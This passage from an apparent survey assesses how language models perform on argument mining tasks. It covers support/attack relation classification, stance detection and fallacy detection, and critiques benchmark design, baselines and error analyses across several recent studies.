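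*AMELIA*, a project by Savingy and Yun (2025), used isolated pairs of statements but added "no relation" as a third answer. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, received the topic and two statements. Its F1 was 0.28 with instructions alone and 0.36 with one example per label, close to the 0.33 expected from random guessing among three equally common answers. Fine-tuning on relations alone raised F1 to 0.87, and fine-tuning on eight argument tasks together raised it to 0.88. DeBERTa, a smaller network of the BERT family, reached 0.69.

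Savingy and Yun balanced the test set to make the answers equally common, so the score of 0.87 doesn't apply to ordinary text, where most pairs are unlinked. Suppose the model is right about 87 per cent of the pairs in each class. In a text with ten components and nine links, it would find about eight of the links, but it would also wrongly link ten or eleven of the 81 unlinked pairs. More than half the links it reported would be false.

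The sampling method may also have helped the fine-tuned model. Each class came from several datasets, in proportion to how many examples of that class each dataset had. A dataset with mostly attacks would therefore contribute mostly attacks, and the model could use the style of the text as a clue to the answer. In the paper's worked example for claim detection, one dataset supplied 252 claims and only 54 non-claims. The paper does not give the same breakdown for relations.

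### A debate between models

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, June 2026) tested whether models do better when they argue about the answer. It used gold components from 80 of the Persuasive Essays and considered only pairs from the same paragraph. The model saw the full paragraph with the possible source and target marked, and chose between support, attack and none.

Gemini 2.5 Flash first estimated the probability of each label. Two more copies of Flash then argued for the two most likely labels over two rounds, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the debate. Pro was instructed to penalise links without a basis in the text and to answer "none" if neither side made a good case. In the gated version, the debate took place only if the first model's confidence was 0.70 or lower.

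| Method | Macro F1 | Support | Attack | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, direct question | 0.549 | 0.623 | 0.340 | 0.683 |
| Flash, step by step | 0.560 | 0.636 | 0.327 | 0.716 |
| Pro, single answer | 0.578 | 0.635 | 0.412 | 0.688 |
| Debate on every pair | 0.561 | 0.609 | 0.378 | 0.697 |
| Debate on uncertain pairs | 0.585 | 0.630 | 0.427 | 0.698 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | 0.522 | 0.610 | 0.167 | 0.788 |
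| Always "none" (calculated) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Debating every pair corrected 249 answers and made 236 correct answers wrong. With the gate, the models debated only 332 of the 2,407 pairs, which corrected 84 answers and made 48 wrong. When the first model was confident, it was usually right, but a debater could still mislead the judge by inventing a plausible case.

The gated debate scored only 0.007 higher than a single answer from Pro, and Baba and Chudziak did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. They also appear to have chosen the threshold by comparing results on the test pairs, which favours the gated version. At a threshold of 0.75, the gated version scored 0.571, below Pro alone. The study gives good evidence that debating every pair is a waste of effort, but only weak evidence that selective debate improves accuracy.

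About two thirds of the pairs have no link, so always answering "none" would earn an F1 of 0.80 on that class, and every prompted method scored lower. Unless their "none" answers were less reliable than chance, these methods must have assigned a link to more than a fifth of the unlinked pairs. RoBERTa did much better on "none" and had the best weighted F1, 0.721, compared with 0.672 for the gated debate. The best system therefore depends on whether the tester cares more about finding the rare attacks or about avoiding false links.

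### From marked pairs to whole conversations

Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on the hardest version of the task, which is to find both the components and the links in a whole conversation. The conversations came from the BBC programme *Question Time*, Reddit threads about the 2016 US presidential debates, and a collaborative mystery game. The prompts included up to five solved examples.

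On *Question Time*, the model with the best recall for links had a recall of 0.24 and a precision of 0.40. Another model had the best precision, 0.44, with a recall of 0.22. The same two models had a recall of at most 0.17 on Reddit and 0.08 on the game. Once a model had paired the right components, it nearly always recognised a support and was good at recognising attacks, so the researchers identify pairing as the main bottleneck.

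Missing components explain part of the low recall on links. The model with the best precision found 64 per cent of the *Question Time* components, even though an overlap of half the text counted as a match. If such errors are independent, the model would have found both ends of only 41 per cent of links (0.64 × 0.64). Its recall of 0.22 would then be about half the maximum possible with the components it found.

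This test also made it easy to determine the direction of each link, because the schema required the source to come later in the conversation than the target. All four links in the passage about the charge happen to follow that rule, but the link in "A charge would cut traffic, so the city should introduce one" does not, because the supporting statement comes first.

| Study | What the model received | Pairs to judge | Best F1 for a language model |
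|---|---|---|---|
| Gorur and colleagues | two isolated statements | linked pairs in a known direction | 0.75 |
| Cabessa and colleagues, types | paragraph, gold components and links | linked pairs | 0.96 |
| Cabessa and colleagues, links | paragraph and gold components | all pairs in the paragraph | 0.84 |
| Savingy and Yun | topic and two isolated statements | equal numbers of support, attack and none | 0.88 |
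| Baba and Chudziak | paragraph and gold components | pairs in the same paragraph | 0.59 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | whole conversation | all pairs | 0.30 |

The last figure is the F1 calculated from a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.24. The table can't isolate the effect of the setting, because the models differ as well as the tasks, and only Cabessa and colleagues and Savingy and Yun fine-tuned the models behind these scores. But it does show why a relation score means little without a description of the model's input.

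### How well the failures are documented

Models have scored worse on attacks than on supports. The best attack score in the debate study was 0.427, compared with 0.630 for supports under the same method. In the experiments by Gorur and colleagues, where models chose only between support and attack, Llama 2 averaged 0.66 on attacks and 0.84 on supports. But a low F1 could mean either that a model missed attacks or that it saw too many. The debate study's test set had only 42 attacks, so few that even an accurate model would score badly. If it caught 80 per cent of them and mistook just 2 per cent of the other pairs for attacks, its F1 would be 0.55. Testers need the recall on attacks to conclude that a model overlooks them.

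The evidence that models link statements because they share a subject is weaker. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* reports very low scores for GPT-4, and an inspection of its answers found that it tended to call unrelated pairs related. The paper suggests that GPT-4 has a broader idea of a relation than the dataset allows, so the errors may be partly due to how the dataset defines a relation. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) attributes a prompted model's mistakes to superficial word cues, but supports this with examples from one debate.

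That paper did measure a related sign of false links. In the prompted model's output, 17.75 per cent of attacks were between arguments by the same author, and 14.93 per cent of supports were between arguments by different authors. A method that also used the probabilities the model assigned to each answer reduced these figures to 7.17 and 1.08 per cent. Some of these links may be correct, because people sometimes criticise their own earlier points or help an opponent. To show that shared subject matter causes false links, a tester would have to compare unlinked pairs on the same subject, such as sentences 4 and 5, with unlinked pairs on different subjects, which none of these experiments did.

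Bhargava and colleagues inspected the predictions by hand and found that, on Reddit and the mystery game, models mostly linked immediate neighbours. They counted how many gold links span at least three sentences but did not report recall separately for those links, so the evidence that models miss long links comes only from this inspection. About a quarter of the links in these two corpora are that long, compared with 8 per cent in the *Question Time* test set. The models failed to find three quarters of all links on *Question Time*, and missing every long link would explain only a small part of that failure.

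The direction of links has had less attention than any of these. A tester can measure it easily by scoring the links twice, once counting direction and once ignoring it. If the score is much higher when direction is ignored, the model is linking the right statements but either confusing reasons with conclusions or reversing the corpus's convention for which way links point.

### From correct pairs to a whole argument

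A model can score well on pairs and still get few whole maps right, because each map depends on many decisions. A text with ten components has 90 ordered pairs. If errors were independent, a model that classified 99 per cent of pairs correctly would get all 90 right in only 40 per cent of such texts, and one that classified 95 per cent correctly would do so in 1 per cent. A wrong link may be trivial or may detach half the argument from its conclusion, but F1 gives both errors the same weight.

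Separate answers can also contradict each other. A model might label sentence 3 as support for sentence 4 and, in another answer, label 4 as support for 3. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but together they make the argument circular. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* prevents this by letting the model choose only premises it has not already placed, so the lack of circular arguments in its maps is no evidence that the model detected the circularity.

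A model could also label sentences 5 and 6 correctly just by noticing that they disagree, without understanding how sentence 6 helps the claim. To follow the argument's structure, it has to combine two attacks, sentence 6 on sentence 5 and sentence 5 on the claim, and see that removing sentence 6 would leave the claim less well defended.

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026), who also ran the debate study, asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review whole argument maps of 112 short texts, both in their correct form and with planted defects. The model caught 97 per cent of the circular chains of support and nearly all the missing fields and broken references. This is weak evidence of understanding, since an ordinary program finds the same defects in about a millisecond without interpreting the text. The maps were also small, with three to ten nodes each.

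Gemini also objected to 11 of the 112 correct maps. It objected to 8 of the 58 maps that contained an undercut, a statement that blocks an inference (13.8 per cent), and to 3 of the 54 that did not (5.6 per cent). In some cases it treated the blocking statement as a supporting premise, although the prompt explained the convention. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance. It could also come from the format, which lists undercuts as a special kind of premise within the argument they block. A model could misread that notation while understanding the original text.

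## Judging whether a passage is for or against a position

A model can often tell support from attack by checking whether two statements take the same side. Working out which side a statement takes is a separate task called stance detection. The model has only two or three answers to choose from, but when one of them is "neither", strong recent models still get between a fifth and a quarter of the items wrong.

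### Targets and labels

A tester first has to choose the target, which is the person, policy or statement that a passage may be for or against. Some debates have more than one natural target. In the gun debate, "for" could mean for guns or for stricter gun laws, so the prompt has to specify which. The passage may not mention the target. For example, "Buses should come first in the centre" doesn't mention a charge on cars, but it most likely supports one. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) deliberately included tweets of this kind in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*.

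The tester must also choose the labels. The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) asks for the "expressed or implied opinion" and accepts only "favor" or "against", so a model cannot answer that a text takes no side. Most datasets add a third label, and according to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), some have a fourth for text that asks about the target without taking a position.

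The third label means different things in different datasets. In VAST, a collection of English texts with 759 targets in its test set, "neutral" includes text that has nothing to do with the target. In the UKP corpus, the third label is "no argument", which includes opinions given without evidence or reasoning. But according to *Transfer Learning of Lexical Semantic Families for Argumentative Discourse Units Identification* (2022), a plain fact may count as an argument in that corpus if someone can use it to support or oppose the topic, even if the writer was not arguing for anything.

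| Sentence | Writer's stance on the charge | Label under the UKP definition |
|---|---|---|
| The city should charge cars to enter the centre. | for | no argument |
| A charge would cut traffic there. | for | for |
| Traffic fell by a fifth in a city that introduced a charge. | arguably neither | for |
| The council will vote in March. | neither | no argument |

A model that judged the writer's stance perfectly would mislabel the first and third sentences under the UKP definition. With only two labels, it would also have to guess a side for the last sentence.

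### Why tone is a poor guide

A sentence can be negative in tone and still support its target, like the earlier remark that traffic in the centre is unbearable. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for researchers who study political beliefs, gives an example of the reverse, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but against Trump.

A passage's tone often doesn't match its stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) analyses 4,063 tweets on five topics, each tweet labelled for both tone and stance. Half of the tweets about climate change were negative in tone, yet 59 per cent supported the view that it is a real concern, so at least 9 per cent were both negative and supportive. Of the tweets about atheism, 60 per cent were positive and 63 per cent were against it, so at least 23 per cent were both. A model that judged stance by tone alone would get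 all of these wrong. Mohammad and colleagues found that knowing a tweet's tone helps to identify its stance but isn't enough on its own.

### Two corpora and four prompts

The most detailed recent study of this task is by Pietroń and colleagues. Its September 2025 version used only 200 items from each part of its two corpora, while the current version uses about 2,000 or more.

The first corpus is UKP, which covers eight topics: abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun laws, the minimum wage, nuclear energy, marijuana and school uniforms. *Explainable Topic-Enhanced Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources* (2023) reports 4,944 sentences for, 6,195 against and 14,353 with no argument. Pietroń and colleagues describe the sentences as online comments, but *TACAM* (2019) lists the sources as news reports, editorials, blogs, debate forums and encyclopedia articles. These sources may help explain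 why so many sentences are purely descriptive.

The second corpus, Args.me, contains arguments from debate websites. The researchers used 47,992 arguments from three sites. Each argument comes with a thesis that it either supports or opposes.

The study compares its results with random guessing, which would get 33.3 per cent on UKP and 50 per cent on Args.me. Always giving the most common answer is a harder baseline, which would get 56 per cent on UKP and an average of 61 per cent across the three websites in Args.me.

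The ten models were six Llama models from Meta, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.2, the only one without public weights. The researchers had not trained any of them on the task. Each model answered four versions of the question. The table shows average accuracy over the eight UKP topics, calculated from the study's detailed results.

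| Prompt | Target | Answer format | GPT-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, short | topic, such as "nuclear energy" | words | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| 2, with a full thesis | statement, such as "Nuclear energy should be developed" | letters | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| 3, mentions the public debate | topic | words | 79.9% | 74.5% |
| 4, short | topic | letters | 78.5% | 80.2% |

Averaged over the four prompts, GPT-5.2 scored 78.0 per cent on UKP and 91.9 per cent on Args.me, the best result on each. The most common error on UKP was to label a sentence as for or against when it contained no argument. Args.me is easier partly because it has no third label for such sentences, which makes this error impossible.

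Prompt 2 did badly with both models. The researchers suspect that their full statements were sometimes narrower than the original debates. For example, the statement on the minimum wage was that it "is justified and should be increased", so a sentence could support having a minimum wage without supporting an increase. Another possible explanation is that prompt 2 called the third option "neutral", while the other prompts called it "no argument". A model that takes "neutral" literally will label a favorable opinion given without a reason as "for", as in the first row of the earlier table, which is an error under the UKP definition. This fits the finding that prompt 2 was especially likely to lead models to label neutral sentences as supporting, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

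Prompt 4 was the unstable prompt on Args.me. On Debatepedia, one of the websites in that dataset, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 59 per cent with prompt 4 and 91 per cent with prompt 3. Testing with prompt 4 alone would have suggested that the model could barely do the task.

The researchers also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They tried it only on the Llama models, because the others have a built-in reasoning mode. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of the three largest Llama models by about 4 points on UKP but lowered it by 4 to 5 points on Args.me.

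These figures compare one chain-of-thought prompt with the average of four ordinary ones. The chain-of-thought prompt was an extended version of prompt 1, so prompt 1 alone is a fairer comparison. By that comparison, the gain on UKP shrinks to between 1 and 3 points and the loss on Args.me grows to between 8 and 9. The loss, which the paper doesn't explain, is therefore better established than the gain.

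### Letting the prompts vote

After each answer, the researchers asked the model how certain it was, from 0 to 100. They then combined the four answers using three different rules. Suppose a model gives these answers for "Some drivers would take the bus instead":

| Prompt | Answer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no argument | 30 |
| 2 | for | 95 |
| 3 | no argument | 35 |
| 4 | no argument | 25 |

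A simple vote chooses "no argument", by three to one. A weighted vote adds up the certainties and chooses "for", by 95 to 90, because the one "for" answer has a higher certainty than the other three combined. The third rule, tiebreak, uses certainty only to settle ties, so here it agrees with the simple vote. If prompt 4 had also produced "for", with a certainty of 25, the vote would be tied. The simple rule would then choose at random, and tiebreak would choose "for", by 120 to 65.

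On UKP, simple voting and tiebreak each improved on the average single prompt by about 4.5 points, and weighted voting by 2.4. On Args.me, all three improved on it by between 2.6 and 2.9 points. Weighted voting works less well when a model's certainty is only weakly related to its accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model often gave a certainty of zero, even though it did better than chance.

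With tiebreak voting, gpt-oss-120b rose from 77.2 to 82.1 per cent on UKP and overtook GPT-5.2, a larger model, which rose from 78.0 to 80.4. The detailed results suggest that gpt-oss-120b started behind only because of prompt 3, with which it scored just 59.2 per cent on nuclear energy and 58.1 per cent on school uniforms. Those figures almost exactly match the shares of "no argument" sentences in the two topics, so the model must have given that answer nearly every time. The other three prompts produced no such failures, and with them gpt-oss-120b averaged 78.4 per cent before voting, compared with 77.3 for GPT-5.2.

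Voting's gain was also smaller when measured against the best single prompt instead of the average, at 1.9 points for gpt-oss-120b and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. Still, a tester rarely knows in advance which prompt will be best, and voting protected the result from the two failed runs. Even a weak prompt can help. Dropping prompt 2 lowered the voted accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 82.1 to 81.5, presumably because that prompt led to different mistakes than the others did.

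The final lead is also smaller on macro F1, 0.798 to 0.793. GPT-5.2 found more of the real arguments but also labelled more sentences as arguments where the annotators had found none. Those errors greatly reduced its accuracy because most of the sentences contain no argument.

### What the models got wrong

Pietroń and colleagues then examined the errors that GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and the DeepSeek model made on UKP. The table paraphrases one of their examples for each error pattern.

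| Pattern | Errors counted | Example | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text read as an argument | the most common type | Cocaine has a medical use, yet cartels control its production. | for legalising marijuana |
| Contrast ("but", "although") | 6,876 | We support the right to own guns, but we must keep them from the wrong people. | no argument |
| Lost reference of "this" or "that" | 433 | That's because shooting back in a mass shooting makes things worse. | against stricter gun laws |
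| Facts read literally | 2,030 | A study found that students without uniforms had higher self-perception scores. | no argument |
| Rhetorical questions, irony and implied criticism | about 2,200 | If students dislike uniforms, why force them to wear them? | no argument |
| Multiple negation | 154 | Lower murder rates in states without the death penalty are not evidence that deterrence fails. | no argument |

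The clearest failure of understanding is misreading a rhetorical question. Someone who asks why students should be forced to wear uniforms they dislike is arguing against uniforms and giving the students' dislike as the reason.

The other patterns are harder to interpret. The researchers attribute the errors with "that" to a failure to connect the word to what came before. But UKP consists of separate sentences, and the prompts contained only the sentence and the topic, so the model had nothing to connect the word to. Some of these sentences are clear without context, including the one about shooting back. Where the answer depends on the previous sentence, the error comes from how the test presents the text.

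Whether a model has misjudged a factual sentence depends on the definition of an argument. The study about uniforms counts as an argument under the UKP definition because an opponent of uniforms could use it. The prompts did not include that definition, and a model could reasonably treat a research finding as information. In the cocaine example, a model made the opposite error by treating a factual sentence as an argument when the annotators did not. Telling a model to consider how someone might use each fact would probably fix the first kind of error but cause more of the second. About 60 per cent of the literal readings came from gpt-oss-120b, while GPT-5.2 rarely made this mistake.

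According to the paper's error codes, the annotators also marked both the contrast example and the negation example "against". But the first supports stricter gun laws, the target in the prompt, and the second defends the death penalty. Either the codes or the gold labels appear to be wrong, so neither example is good evidence that a model misread the sentence.

### Why counting errors does not identify their cause

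The researchers say the most frequent failure involves contrast. They suggest that models judge a passage's side from its first clause and give too little weight to what follows "but". The 6,876 errors can't establish this, because "but" and "although" are also common in sentences that models get right.

The paper does not show that contrast causes difficulty, because it does not give separate error rates for sentences with and without contrast, or even the share of correct answers that involve contrast. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sentences contain a contrast word, and that a model gets 22 per cent of sentences wrong whether they contain one or not. Someone who looked only at the errors would find 66 apparent failures to understand "but", although the word had made no difference.

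It also doesn't give the total number of errors examined. Judging by the accuracy figures, the three models made roughly 53,000 errors over the four prompts, or about 13,000 per prompt, so the 6,876 could be anything from an eighth to a half of the total.

The types of error also fit the explanation poorly. A model that follows the wrong clause should mostly confuse "for" with "against", but in 4,342 of these errors, or 63 per cent, the model gave a side to a sentence that the annotators had marked "no argument".

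A direct test would use pairs of sentences such as these:

> A charge would be hard on some drivers, but it would cut traffic.
>
> A charge would cut traffic, but it would be hard on some drivers.

The two passages contain the same statements, but most readers would take the first as leaning in favour of the charge and the second as leaning against it. A model that judged each passage by its first clause would get both wrong.

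### When a passage only implies its stance

Another recent study did compare right answers with wrong ones. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, rated how much a reader has to infer to get from a text to its stance. The rating has seven parts, each scored from 0 to 4. They cover whether the text mentions the target, whether it is really about the target, how indirect it is, how much background knowledge and context it needs, how debatable the label is, and how far the tone differs from the stance. The index combines the average with the highest score, so that a single severe obstacle counts heavily:

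SICI = 0.65 × (average score / 4) + 0.35 × (highest score / 4)

If the target is a charge on cars entering the city centre, the sentence "Fewer people would drive to the shops" never mentions the target (4), and residents and shopkeepers might use it to argue opposite sides. If its seven scores were 4, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 0, the average would be 2.29 and the index 0.72. "The city should charge cars to enter the centre" would score close to 0.

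Niu and Zhang used tweets and texts from VAST. Among the 1,960 items that took a side, accuracy was 0.755 for those with an index below 0.45, 0.605 for those between 0.45 and 0.70, and 0.323 for the rest. Across individual items, the index correlated only modestly with correctness (−0.24), but much more strongly than text length (0.06) or the amount of negation (−0.02) did. So negation in general didn't make these texts harder to judge, although rare cases of double negation still might.

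The type of error also changed, from too many "against" answers on easier texts to too many "none" answers on the hardest ones. Of 87 tweets that were against their target and had an index of at least 0.70, 68 received the label "none". GPT-4o was better overall than the smaller GPT-4o-mini but answered "none" even more often on hard texts.

None of the more elaborate prompting methods beat a plain prompt on 187 of the hardest tweets. Accuracy was 58.3 per cent with the plain prompt and 57.8 per cent with added text from Wikipedia, one tweet fewer. Solved examples and a debate between models each gave 47.1 per cent. Niu and Zhang conclude that many of these texts don't contain enough information to determine the stance.

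That is plausible, but it weakens the case for calling the errors failures of reasoning. One part of the index measures whether the gold label is debatable, so some of the fall in accuracy must come from disputed labels. GPT-4o-mini also produced the ratings. Two other models largely agreed with it on a sample of 200, but Niu and Zhang did not check the ratings against human judgement. The newest models they tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024.

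*Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) also found that models judge stance better when the text names its target. About a fifth of the targets in its test set were implicit.

### Whether models assume a side from the topic

A model that treats opposition as the usual view of the death penalty may label a sentence "against" without properly accounting for its content. Pietroń and colleagues found signs of this in the combined errors of the three models. On the death penalty, 43.2 per cent of errors were neutral sentences labelled as opposing it, while on marijuana the most common error was to label neutral sentences as supporting legalisation.

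These percentages also need a baseline, because more than half of the UKP sentences are neutral. The last column below is calculated by assuming that errors are spread across the gold labels in proportion to each label's size, and that models misread neutral sentences as "for" and "against" equally often.

| Topic | Most common error | Share of errors | Share expected without a lean |
|---|---|---|---|
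| Death penalty | neutral read as against | 43.2% | 28.5% |
| Marijuana | neutral read as for | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Abortion | neutral read as against | 32.3% | 30.9% |
| Gun laws | neutral read as against | 32.3% | 28.3% |
| Cloning | neutral read as against | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Minimum wage | neutral read as for | 30.3% | 27.2% |
| School uniforms | neutral read as against | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Nuclear energy | neutral read as against | 28.8% | 29.6% |

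Models lean clearly towards "against" on the death penalty, and their figures for marijuana and cloning are somewhat above the baseline. The researchers also cite abortion as an example of this lean, but its figure is about what one would expect with no lean.

When gpt-oss-120b mistook a neutral sentence about the death penalty for an argument, it labelled the sentence "against" two thirds of the time. This is weaker evidence of topic bias than it first appears, because it roughly matches the corpus, where 71 per cent of the real arguments on the topic are against the death penalty. The model's errors on real arguments are stronger evidence. Arguments for the death penalty accounted for 37.7 per cent of its errors and arguments against for 21.2 per cent, even though the corpus has only 457 arguments for and 1,111 against. The model was therefore about four times as likely to get a supporting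 argument wrong as an opposing one. That is the best evidence of topic bias in the study, although the supporting arguments may also have been harder to recognise.

A tester can rule that out by keeping the sentence and reversing the target. If "The death penalty should be allowed" becomes "The death penalty should be abolished", every "for" should become "against" and vice versa. If a model puts a sentence on the same side of both targets, its judgments are inconsistent, regardless of the gold label.

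In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and had seven models judge the sentiment towards the politician in six languages. Since only the name changed, any systematic difference had to come from what the model associated with the name. The models were biased in favour of left-wing politicians and against far-right ones, and the larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing the real names with invented ones made the results somewhat more reliable. The models judged sentiment towards a person, so the results don't show how large the bias would be for stances on policies, but the method would work there too.

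Information in the prompt can also bias the answer. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) reports that adding Wikipedia or web text about the target tended to make models less accurate, because they often adopted the stance and tone of the added text.

Information about a passage's author may improve accuracy. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), which presents a benchmark for political bias in Bangla news, cites an experiment on a political forum in which such information improved accuracy by 17.5 to 38.5 per cent. Whether this counts as better stance detection depends on the definition of stance. The guide *Stance Detection* defines it as how an individual would answer a proposition, and a person's earlier posts are good evidence of that. But a model could then get the right answer without understanding the passage, so a test of argument analysis should leave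 out the author's history.

### Current models and the third label

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested more recent models on VAST and on ZS-CSD, a set of Chinese conversations in which the model has to judge the last message. They also included Jev, a model designed to choose from a fixed list of options. On VAST, GPT-5.6 had a macro F1 of 0.781, Jev 0.779 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.745. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.799 after fine-tuning on VAST.

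The models' scores differed much more on the conversations. GPT-5.6 scored 0.736 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.724, while Jev fell to 0.584 and the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.609. In a conversation, "Exactly" can support or oppose the target depending on what the previous speaker said. All the prompted models also did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 scored 0.780 on noun phrases and 0.707 on claims. Li, Ning and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they can contain negations and conditions, but they didn't test this separately.

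GPT-5.6 confused "for" with "against" in only 35 of the 2,584 conversations, compared with 101 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and 373 for Jev. GPT-5.6's accuracy was 74.65 per cent, or about 655 errors, so roughly 95 per cent of its errors involved the neutral label. Its F1 was about 0.8 on each side but only 0.59 on "neutral", which in this dataset can mean that a message is off the subject or takes no clear position. The researchers had turned off GPT-5.6's reasoning and given it up to 100 conversations at once, so its scores may understate what it can do.

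When GPT-5.6 and the annotators agreed that a message in these conversations took a side, the model nearly always chose the correct one. Its low overall score came from disagreements about whether a message took a side, which is also what datasets define most differently. Testers should therefore report how often a model mistakes one side for the other separately from how often it misjudges whether a message takes a side.

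## Telling fallacious arguments from acceptable ones of the same form

Like tests of stance, tests of fallacies involve two decisions that are best scored separately. In detection, a model decides whether an argument is fallacious, and in classification, it decides which fallacy the argument commits. Detection can be harder, even though it offers two possible answers and classification offers eight or more. Detection requires the model to judge whether the argument is any good, whereas a model can often name a fallacy from the argument's form alone.

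### The same scheme, used well and badly

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, explain the difference with an appeal to a climatologist and the same appeal to a talk-show host. An invented version of the pair might read:

> A climatologist says that the Arctic will keep losing sea ice, so we should expect less of it.
>
> A talk-show host says that the Arctic will keep losing sea ice, so we should expect less of it.

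Both arguments appeal to expert opinion, like the earlier one about the television chef. The critical questions for this scheme are whether the source is a genuine expert in the relevant field and is speaking within that field. Only the climatologist meets these conditions, so only the second argument, which relies on the talk-show host, commits the fallacy of appeal to authority. Both arguments have the same conclusion, so a model can't tell them apart by checking whether it is true.

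Many other fallacies have acceptable counterparts. The examples below are invented, and most return to the plan to charge cars.

| Scheme | Fallacious use | Acceptable use | Question that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation from a sample | Traffic fell in one city with a charge, so charges cut traffic. | Traffic fell in 18 of the 20 cities with a charge, so charges usually cut traffic. | Is the sample large and varied enough? |
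| Choice between alternatives | Either we charge drivers or the centre comes to a standstill. | The law allows a charge or a ban, and the council has rejected a ban, so only a charge is left. | Are these really the only options? |
| Attack on character | The treasurer was once fined for speeding, so we should doubt these accounts. | The treasurer has falsified accounts twice, so we should doubt these ones. | Does the fault bear on the claim? |

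Most of this research uses the account of schemes by the philosopher Douglas Walton, who listed more than sixty of them. Answering a scheme's critical questions often requires knowledge that isn't in the argument, such as who counts as an expert on sea ice.

### What false alarms do to precision

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable arguments that a detector wrongly flags as fallacious. When fallacies are rare, even a modest rate can ruin the detector's precision. As an illustration, suppose that 10 per cent of 1,000 arguments are fallacious and that a detector catches 80 of those 100. Then

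precision = 80 / (80 + 900 × false-positive rate)

| False-positive rate | Acceptable arguments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 0.64 |
| 17% | 153 | 0.34 |
| 38% | 342 | 0.19 |
| 59% | 531 | 0.13 |

When the detector wrongly flags 17 per cent of acceptable arguments as fallacious, it judges 83 per cent of all the arguments correctly, but two-thirds of its flags are wrong. For four-fifths of them to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about 2 per cent of acceptable arguments.

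A measured false-positive rate depends on which acceptable arguments the test contains. If they are all remarks like "I love the snow", a detector can score well without being tested on an acceptable appeal to an expert.

### What the datasets contain besides fallacies

LOGIC, which Jin and colleagues published in 2022, has 2,449 short examples of 13 fallacies, mostly from quizzes and other teaching material. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) compare datasets in *CoCoLoFa* and report that LOGIC contains no acceptable arguments. A program that called every example a fallacy would always be right, so LOGIC can only test how well a program classifies fallacies by type.

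In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) improved classification on LOGIC by describing the fallacies' forms more fully. They had a language model extract about three to six patterns for each type of fallacy, such as the step from "many people believe X" to "X must be true". When GPT-4o had to match each argument to a pattern before naming the fallacy, its accuracy rose from 62.7 to 73.5 per cent. This gain is useful because large language models generally lag behind smaller neural models on this task, even on textbook examples, as *The Facts Speak for Themselves* (Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz, 2025) reports. But acceptable arguments can fit the same patterns, so the method might also cause more false alarms, and LOGIC cannot be used to check this. On 105 Reddit comments from a dataset with a no-fallacy class, adding the patterns to the prompt raised o4-mini's accuracy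 from 82.8 to 84.7 per cent, a difference of about two comments.

*MAFALDA* combines texts from earlier datasets. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) annotated 200 of them by hand and found 260 fallacies. The text they left unmarked serves as the no-fallacy class. They could also give a passage several acceptable labels, one of which could be "no fallacy".

MAFALDA defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly all everyday reasoning, including the argument that relies on the climatologist, who could be mistaken. The annotators evidently applied it less strictly, because the no-fallacy class contains ordinary arguments. But a model given this definition in its prompt might reasonably flag almost every argument as fallacious.

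CoCoLoFa has 7,706 comments on 648 news articles, and 3,130 of the comments are labelled as free of fallacies. Yeh and colleagues paid 143 crowd workers to write them with suggestions from GPT-4. In the first three rounds, the researchers assigned each task one of eight fallacies, with a probability of 10 per cent each, or a comment without fallacious logic, with a probability of 20 per cent. In the fourth round, they raised the probability of a comment without fallacious logic to 60 per cent to collect more acceptable comments. People who only have to avoid fallacies have no particular reason to write a good appeal to authority, and most will support their opinion with some other kind of reason.

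The labels in CoCoLoFa therefore record what the writers were supposed to produce, which is not always what they produced. Two linguists reviewed 237 of the comments. Their kappa was 0.68 on slippery slopes and 0.63 on appeals to the majority, but only 0.28 on whether a comment belonged in the no-fallacy class. Most of their disagreements were about whether a comment was fallacious, not about which fallacy it contained. Singh and colleagues add that in 12 of the 237 comments, the writer had tried to commit a fallacy but had produced an acceptable argument. A model that correctly judged such a comment acceptable would be marked wrong.

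Yeh and colleagues nevertheless report that fine-tuned BERT-type models reached an F1 of 0.86 for detection and 0.87 for classification. On these scores, detection looks nearly as easy as classification, although the experts found detection much harder to agree on. This may be because the models learned how comments read when their writers are trying to include a fallacy.

### An early warning from fourteen arguments

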